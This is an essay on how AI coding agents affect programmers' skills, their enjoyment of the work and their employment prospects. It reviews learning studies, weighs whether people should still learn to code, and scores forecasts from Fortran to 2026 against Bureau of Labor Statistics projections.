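Naur's reasons for thinking that only people can hold a theory of a program have aged less well. Changing a program well means seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and he argued that nobody can put such resemblances into rules, just as nobody can for faces or tunes. In 1985 that seemed to rule out computers. Neural networks have since learned to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing the rules. An agent that could justify every part of a program and make changes that fit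 it would pass Ryle's test for having a theory as well as a person does.

Agents also do something close to what Naur called impossible. Unless someone has saved notes, an agent starts each job with no information about the program and works out what it needs from the files. It does this well enough to fix many real bugs. But if nobody wrote down the reason for the three-day delay, the agent can't find it in the files or get it from a former colleague.

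Barn and Clark, in a paper replying to Naur, argue that a program can have several theories and that people must be able to state them independently of the program. If running the program is the only way to test a theory against the requirements, they say, the test comes too late. On this view, the library can manage without anyone who wrote the code, as long as somebody can say what the reminders should do and why.

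Naur wanted firms to give programmers permanent positions and the status of engineers or lawyers, because a firm can't easily replace the people who understand its programs. That is still a good reason to keep some programmers, but fewer than in 1985, since one person directing agents may be able to understand a system that once took a team to write. Agents have also made it much easier to rewrite a program from scratch.

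### An experiment on learning

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how well people understand code that AI helped them write. The 52 participants were developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. A random half could use a chat assistant that would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone had 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. They then took a quiz without AI.

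Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but it is statistically significant either way. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which is a concern because people who supervise agents most need to be able to find faults.

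How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
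| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people who used AI to help them understand averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without it. The other 12 averaged 33%. People chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may simply have asked better questions. Still, the two highest scorers let the AI write the code and learned by questioning it, which is a small piece of evidence against Hayes's view that he has to write a program himself to get the benefit.

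Willison (2023) hoped that AI would spare beginners much of the frustration that James Somers had described in The New Yorker, but beginners learn from some obstacles, while others only waste their time. The group without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think its members learned to debug by fixing them. In a pilot, however, people without AI got stuck on basic Python syntax unrelated to Trio, and only 60% of them finished, so the researchers added hints about syntax to the main study.

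### Students using chatbots and agents

Later experiments with students found a similar trade-off. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 undergraduates three short C programming problems. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the problems, against 69% for those with only a web search. The ChatGPT users remembered less about the work immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less to begin with. They credited themselves with 45% of the code they submitted, while the web search users credited themselves with 81% of theirs.

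*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing Naur's idea. In the study, 54 computing students built a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their code, while the rest used a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines. The students then answered questions about their own code and had to extend it without the agent, for instance by adding a new way to win.

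The agent users built better games faster but understood their code much less well. They did only slightly better at extending it, and worse once the researchers adjusted for the better code they started from. Novices with agents submitted code as accurate as that of more skilled students, so a teacher who marked only the finished game couldn't have told them apart. The agent users knew they understood less and still preferred the agent. One student asked what the point was of learning it all when AI could build it.

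Not every study finds a loss. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier experiment in which beginners learning Python did better with AI than without it and remembered about as much a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that people's later performance without AI is either unchanged or worse, depending on how they use it, and cautions that nobody has shown that AI is eroding learning at scale. All these experiments were short and used models well behind today's, and the quiz on Trio came minutes after the tasks.

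### Which skills does a supervisor need?

These losses matter at work only if people still need the skills. O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* describes how programmers once entered binary code by flipping switches on the front of the computer. Hardly anyone regrets losing that skill, and a developer who never learns Trio may be no worse off either.

Few programmers need to read machine code, because compilers hardly ever make mistakes. Agents still make mistakes, and someone has to find them. Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026), in *Skills for the future software profession*, report that researchers and practitioners at two round-tables saw checking code become more important as agents took over writing it. If agents become as reliable as compilers, or can check each other's work that well, finding mistakes will no longer be a reason to learn to write code. Until then, it is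 the best reason for an employer to pay for the skill, though a firm may need only a few people who have it.

AI can also teach. Someone stuck on the Python library Trio can ask for an explanation at whatever level they need, which few beginners could do before. Anthropic points out that Claude Code and ChatGPT both offer modes designed for learning, and *Agents That Teach* (2026) argues that agents should help developers keep learning as they work. But people under pressure to finish can ignore the explanation, so employers who want staff to learn will probably have to give them time for it.

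### Is it still enjoyable?

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 people who program with AI how strongly they agreed with 26 statements about working with and without it. A score of 5 means strong agreement.

| Statement, in short | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I get so absorbed that I lose track of time | 4.25 | 3.02 |
| I control the design of the code | 4.54 | 3.38 |
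| I lose track of what code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I write large blocks of original code | 3.44 | 3.52 |

The last row is odd, and some people may have counted the AI's code as their own. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), 82% of professionals said they spent less time writing code.

The drop was concentrated among people with at least five years' experience. Less experienced people reported hardly any difference overall, perhaps because most of them had never programmed without AI for long. Nine people who had never used AI for programming expected it to be much worse than its users found it. The sample is small and people relied partly on memory, but the pattern suggests that much of the loss falls on programmers who had come to love the old way of working.

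What is lost also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Mali and colleagues cite a survey of 481 programmers who most wanted to hand over writing tests and documentation, and least wanted to give up building new features, the part they enjoyed most. AI agents now build features too. Some programmers like the new job, however. Several told a New York Times reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI Bring 'the End of Computer Programming As We Know It'?*, that they felt a bit like Steve Jobs.

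Enjoying a job doesn't guarantee a salary for doing it. If the work becomes duller, firms may have to pay more to keep experienced staff, but they won't bring back hand-coding to please them. Programming is much safer as a craft. Hayes can keep his code editor for as long as he likes, just as people still knit jumpers that a machine could make more cheaply.

### Should people still learn to code?

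Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that the old advice to learn computer science was now almost exactly wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says kids shouldn't learn to code* quotes him as saying that his industry's job was to make computers so easy to use that "nobody has to program". He said that the programming language would be human and that everybody in the world was now a programmer. In May 2025, in a conversation published by the Milken Institute (2025), he said that about 30 million people had benefited from computer science. He also said that people would lose their jobs to "somebody who uses AI", not to AI itself.

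Andrew Ng, who founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, thinks telling people not to learn to code will prove "some of the worst career advice ever given". In *Learn the Language of Software*, he argues that each advance, from punched cards to AI, has made coding easier, so more people should do it. He also thinks people who know some code can direct AI more precisely, and compares this to making pictures for a course. A collaborator who had studied art history could ask an image generator for a particular style and palette, while Ng's own requests gave poor results.

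Both men have something to sell, since Huang's company makes the chips that AI runs on and Ng's letter advertises one of his courses. They agree more than their slogans suggest. Both expect ordinary people to tell computers what to do, but they disagree about whether knowing a programming language helps.

Some evidence supports Ng. In a pilot study described in The MIT Press Reader's *Will AI Render Programming Obsolete?*, people who understood a simple averaging task explained it to others in plain English, and only about half of the listeners could then do it. Plain language is therefore a less dependable way to give instructions than Huang implies, though an agent that asks questions first might do better. Balepur and colleagues also found that students who knew more about web programming understood more of what their agents had built. But Ng argues that marketers and scientists should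 learn some code, and that argument gives them no reason to expect a job as a programmer.

Schools have the strongest reason to keep teaching programming. They still teach arithmetic although every phone has a calculator. A pupil who writes a program to average the class's marks has to decide what to do about someone who missed the test. Noticing that question is the kind of understanding Hayes meant, and it is useful whether a person or an AI writes the code.

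Pupils won't get that benefit if AI does the exercise. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the paid participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next, despite stricter warnings. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site that doesn't enforce any ban on AI. Users whose practice records showed signs of AI use tended to progress more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite programming contests. The exception is probably because qualifying weeds out people who let AI do their practice. Ordinary courses will probably need supervised tests to do the same.

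## How have predictions about programmers fared?

Anyone deciding whether to learn to code has to guess what programmers will be doing in ten years. People have publicly made such guesses since the 1950s, and many expected programmers to have little left to do.

### Predictions before 2023

IBM's engineers proposed Fortran in 1954 in a report claiming it "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". *On the persistent rumors of the programmer's imminent demise* (Mohammadi, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2023) explains why this seemed plausible. To people who had been writing instructions as numbers, a Fortran formula looked like a specification, and the program that translated it seemed to be doing the programming. Fortran did remove much of the work it was meant to. But programmers then attempted much larger systems, and the spectacular software failures of the 1960s and 1970s convinced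 the industry that it needed more programmers. The software engineer David Parnas later called automatic programming "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than the one people already had.

In 1960, Herbert Simon, who won both the Turing Award and the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that it was "far more likely that the programming occupation will become extinct" than that it would become all-powerful, as quoted in Andrew Ng's *Learn the Language of Software*. He was answering the worry that programmers would end up running automated companies, so he was comparing two extremes, and neither has happened. In 1965 he predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. His 1960 forecast looks slightly better if "programmer" is taken narrowly. According to Fortune, the United States had only slightly more people with the job title of computer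 programmer in early 2025 than in 1980, although total employment had grown by nearly 75%. Meanwhile, software developer grew into a separate, much larger occupation.

In the 1980s, people placed their hopes in logic programming. In the language Prolog, a programmer states facts and rules, and the system works out the answer. This works well for simple questions. For example, a library could state that a book is overdue if it is on loan and its due date has passed, then ask which books are overdue. But suppose the library also wants its books in alphabetical order, and the programmer states only that the answer must contain the same books with each title no later than the next. Prolog can then try one order after another. Twenty books have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, which would take 77 years to check at a billion a second, so the programmer still has to program a faster method.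 Mohammadi and colleagues add that Prolog was poor at representing data, so most problems didn't fit it, and that most of those that did were too hard for it.

Japan's government built its Fifth Generation project around logic programming and stores of expert knowledge. The United States, Canada and Europe started similar programmes, partly because they feared Japan would dominate computing as it had cars and electronics. Most of the promised results never came, and funders lost interest. Researchers who had hoped to capture programmers' knowledge in a database settled for building a programming assistant, and the industry kept writing software in C and similar languages.

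In the 1990s, the idea was to assemble programs from existing parts. Government agencies filled public stores with free components, but hardly anyone used them. One reason was that a component has to match a program in many small ways. If it has to match on ten separate points, with a 70% chance on each, it will fit about 3% of the time. Programmers also distrusted code from strangers, and parts written for one overall design often wouldn't work in another. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that reuse worked only when a company planned a whole family of similar programs around shared parts.

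The technical prediction about code reuse eventually came true. Programmers now constantly download shared code from registries such as npm, and there are far more software developers than there were in the 1990s. Model-driven development was less successful, because a diagram as detailed as the code takes about as much work to draw as the code takes to write.

### Why the old failures are weak evidence

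All of these predictions failed, but that isn't enough to conclude that the latest one will fail too, because they failed in two different ways. Prolog and the Fifth Generation project didn't do what their supporters had promised, so they aren't evidence of what happens to programmers when a tool does work. Fortran and shared code did work, and employment grew anyway. Only these few successes are relevant to the argument about jobs.

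Parnas's remark also fits the earlier tools much better than it fits coding agents, which fill in many of the details a request leaves open on their own, sometimes wrongly. The history is therefore decent evidence that people will still have to decide what they want, since no tool has ever removed that need, but poor evidence that they will still write the code.

Lists of failed predictions that programming would end also reflect a selection effect. Programmers can compile them because their occupation still exists, while the people who did calculations by hand for a living, under the job title "computer", have no such lists because their occupation disappeared.

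Mohammadi and colleagues compare the sceptics to the grandmother in a Norman Rockwell painting of a family outing, whose expression is the same on the way home as on the way out. They allowed that language models might be different, but argued that AI's contribution would be limited in scale, because people can fully specify a program only if it is small or a minor variation on a family of existing programs. The Bun rewrite was a third case, a huge program whose old version served as the specification.

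### Scoring the forecasts of 2023 to 2026

The letters in the table stand for five claims that people often confuse: (a) people stop writing code by hand, (b) trained models replace programs, (c) the same software needs fewer people, (d) total employment falls, and (e) the occupation disappears.

| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh, January 2023 | AI will write programs, leaving people "at best, a supervisory role" | None | a | Largely true at Anthropic, less so elsewhere |
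| Yellin, February 2023 | Programmers "need not worry about their jobs" | None | d, e | Right so far for experienced US developers, wrong for many beginners |
| Welsh, May 2023 | Computer science ends | 2030 | b, e | Open, but conventional code is growing fast |
| Emad Mostaque, mid-2023 | "No programmers in five years" | 2028 | e | Open, and very unlikely |
| Mostaque, July 2023 | Many outsourced coders "gone in the next year or two" | July 2025 | d | Wrong |
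| Hayes, September 2023 | Machines are not close to solving interesting computing problems alone | None | a | Fair in 2023, out of date by early 2026 |
| Mohammadi and colleagues, November 2023 | AI will contribute only small programs and small adaptations | None | a | Wrong |
| Matt Garman, June 2024 | Possible that "most developers are not coding" | About mid-2026 | a | Right at some AI companies, unmeasured elsewhere |
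| Mark Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI that can act as a "midlevel engineer" | End of 2025 | c | Too early |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code, then essentially all | September 2025, then March 2026 | a | Too early for the industry, close for Anthropic |
| Eric Schmidt, April 2025 | AI replaces "the vast majority of programmers" | April 2026 | d | Wrong |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work | July 2026 to January 2027 | c | Not met so far |

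Several of these forecasts were more careful than the headlines about them. Garman told Amazon staff he couldn't predict exactly when developers would stop coding. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that people would still have to specify what a program was for, at least for a while.

Welsh's forecast became bolder as other people repeated it. His own date was 2030, but *Coding Sucks Anyway* (2023), a report in The New Stack on a talk he gave that February, put the end of programming within three years. In *Will Coding Jobs Cease to Exist in Three Years*, ajitjaokar turned that into the end of programming jobs "as we know them", while also reporting that Welsh expected the work of product managers and code reviewers to change little. Since reviewers would remain, the forecast was about how people work, and it was roughly right about the most advanced companies. As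 a forecast about jobs, it failed when the three years ended in February 2026. Welsh later told GOTO, a technology podcast, that classical computer science was dying.

Most of the predictions in the table that failed outright were about employment. Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, was talking about coders in countries such as India, and exempted France because its labour laws make firing people hard. Two years later, India's largest IT services company announced that it was cutting about 2% of its staff. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave his prediction a one-year deadline. US employment in computer systems design, the industry with the most coders, was only about 1.5% lower in October 2026 than a year earlier.

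The forecasts about writing code did much better. Amodei was wrong about the industry as a whole in 2025, though in October of that year he said that AI already wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some of its customers. Anthropic's securities filing gives a figure above 90% for September 2026. In *The Many Ends of Programming*, Ray Myers (2025), chief architect at the company that makes the coding agent OpenHands, responded to Amodei by asking what it would take for AI to replace the software on even one mainframe, the kind of large and often decades-old computer that many banks still depend on. That is a harder test, because few customers would accept a payroll system that was only 90% complete.

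Zuckerberg's forecast is hard to score because he never said what a mid-level engineer does. At the end of 2025, the best public model in METR's tests had a 50% success rate on tasks that take human experts just under five hours, and the best agent had recently matched freelancers on 2.5% of paid projects. Most employers would expect more than that from a mid-level engineer. Amodei's January 2026 forecast has a few weeks left, but "most, maybe all" looks unlikely by then, since agents at OpenAI finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October.

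### Who stood to gain

Nearly everyone who predicted rapid change was selling AI or investing in it. Welsh was chief executive of a startup whose AI was meant to support software teams, Amodei and Zuckerberg run companies that build models, and Eric Schmidt invests in AI firms. Predicting that AI will soon do programmers' work is also a way to promote AI products to customers and investors.

The people predicting that programming will survive often have something to sell too. Ng teaches coding courses, and O'Reilly's company publishes books for programmers. Garman sells both AI tools and the cloud computing that developers use, which may be why he could say in 2024 that developers might stop coding and in 2025 that replacing juniors was foolish. He also warned that in ten years firms would have nobody experienced, which can't be checked until 2035.

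A forecaster's commercial interest is a reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. Amodei's prediction of how much code AI would write was closer to what happened than that of Mohammadi and colleagues, who had no obvious product to sell. People inside AI companies can also see models before anyone else.

### The official projections

Every year, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year employment projections for about 800 occupations. The bureau says these describe what would happen if its assumptions held, and are not forecasts of what will happen. But students, career advisers and the people who fund training use them as forecasts, so it is reasonable to check how accurate they were.

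The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that between 2023 and 2033 the number of developers would grow by 17.9% and the number of computer programmers would shrink by 9.6%. It has since lowered its projection for developers twice. The numbers below come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) article on AI, *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), and the Bureau's page on developers.

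| Edition | Developers at the start | Developers ten years later | Growth over the decade | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | 1,692,100 | 1,995,700 | 17.9% | 1.7% |
| 2024–34 | 1,693,800 | 1,961,400 | 15.8% | 1.5% |
| 2025–35 | 1,717,800 | 1,892,600 | 10% | 1.0% |

The Bureau now expects about 103,000 fewer developers in 2035 than it had previously expected for 2033. It still expects developer jobs to grow about three times as fast as all jobs. The number of developers grew by 1.5% between 2023 and 2025, less than half of what the earlier projection implied, though the Bureau doesn't project the years between 2023 and 2033, and two years is a short test.

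The projection for computer programmers did much worse. On its page for the occupation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that jobs would fall from 139,400 in 2023 to 126,000 by 2033, but by 2024 there were only 121,200. The next edition projected a further 6% fall from there, to 113,900 by 2034. The employer survey then found 16% fewer programmers in May 2025 than a year before. If the number of self-employed programmers stayed about the same, the total was roughly 104,000, already below the projection for 2034. Employers may have reclassified some programmers as developers, but the Bureau expected that shift and still projected too slow a fall.

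The 2024 edition also projected that employment in computer systems design would grow from 2.44 million to 2.83 million over the decade. By October 2026 it had instead fallen to 2.37 million, about 3% below where it started.

These misses are partly a result of the Bureau's methods. It extends past relationships between output, productivity and employment forward, assuming that technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) release concedes that if technology advances much faster, these methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". The Bureau also assumes full employment in the final year, which ties the total number of jobs to the size of the labour force. Jobs lost in one occupation therefore reappear in others, so the method can't project a future in which AI leaves millions of people without work.

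Faster productivity growth would not necessarily change the result. If AI doubled the growth rate of output per worker in every industry, the economy in the Bureau's model would produce more with the same number of people in the same jobs. Workers would shift between jobs only if AI raised productivity growth more in some industries than in others. The Bureau says it has no data from which to estimate those differences, so it uses the historical pace.

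The projections account for AI only through adjustments to particular occupations. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, staff make these adjustments conservatively, where there is convincing evidence of a change, and expect most of the changes in a few fields, including computing. AI therefore probably accounts for some of the cut in developers' projected growth. *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, a Bureau poster, explains that AI makes programmers more productive and lets other staff take over some of their tasks. But AI may also raise demand for software by making it cheaper, and insecure AI-written code may create work for testers and security analysts. The Bureau distinguishes sharply between developers and programmers because it expects jobs centred on design to grow more than jobs centred on production.

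In August 2026 the Bureau also began ranking occupations by their exposure to AI. TechInformed reports that web developers are in the most exposed group, yet the Bureau projects that their number will grow by nearly 4% by 2035. A highly exposed occupation can still grow because the Bureau counts an occupation as exposed whether AI replaces its workers or helps them.

### Too low on ability, too high on job losses

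Sceptics mostly underestimated what AI could do, while people who predicted that jobs would vanish within a year or two were wrong. Lesser-known forecasts, as well as famous essays, were too cautious. *2025 in AI predictions* records a 2023 forecast by Jessica Taylor about a small puzzle, which asked for a 20-word sequence with certain words repeated a set number of times. Taylor expected that models in 2025 would still fail at a similar task that people find easy, but later marked the forecast as false. The weakness seemed lasting but was temporary, as with Hayes's word ladders.

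A broader review supports the first half of this pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

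Todd found one exception, the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. What they forecast for six months away tended to happen in six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits this pattern at Anthropic. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and by his account it was doing so at Anthropic by October, about seven months later. For the industry as a whole, the 18 months ended in September 2026, and most other companies are probably further behind than Anthropic.

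Forecasts by people other than company leaders also break the pattern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey were mostly about right. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The larger misses were underestimates, on OSWorld, a test of using a computer (forecast 60%, result 72.6%), and on Cybench, a test of hacking skills (20 points too low). So people who follow the field closely can forecast well over a single year.

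The clearest exception on jobs is the Bureau's own projection for computer programmers, which was far too optimistic. Yellin's reassurance also looks weak, now that there are 19% fewer US developers aged 22 to 25 than at the peak in late 2022. Neither the people who expected a sudden collapse nor those who expected no harm predicted the slower hiring and fewer chances for beginners that followed.

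Any such list is also a biased sample, because journalists repeat the boldest statements, which are more likely to be wrong than the dull ones. Loose scoring, on the other hand, can make almost anyone look good. AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that grades AI leaders' predictions, marked as correct a forecast that AI revenue would pass $100 billion. It did so by adding up the cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which came to $270 billion, much of it unrelated to AI.

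Job losses come later than forecast even when the technology arrives on time, because firms have so far mostly cut hiring rather than laid off programmers. If agents suddenly let a firm manage with half its programmers, and it stopped hiring while 10% of them left each year, it would take more than six years to shrink by half. Losing most programmers in one year, as Eric Schmidt predicted, would take mass layoffs.

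The failed deadlines are therefore weak evidence about 2030. If Todd's rule applied to jobs as it does to abilities, Eric Schmidt's forecast for April 2026 could come true as late as April 2028. The employment figures show no sign of this yet, but a firm that stops hiring for two years because it needs far fewer programmers would look, in the first year, much like one that is just being cautious.
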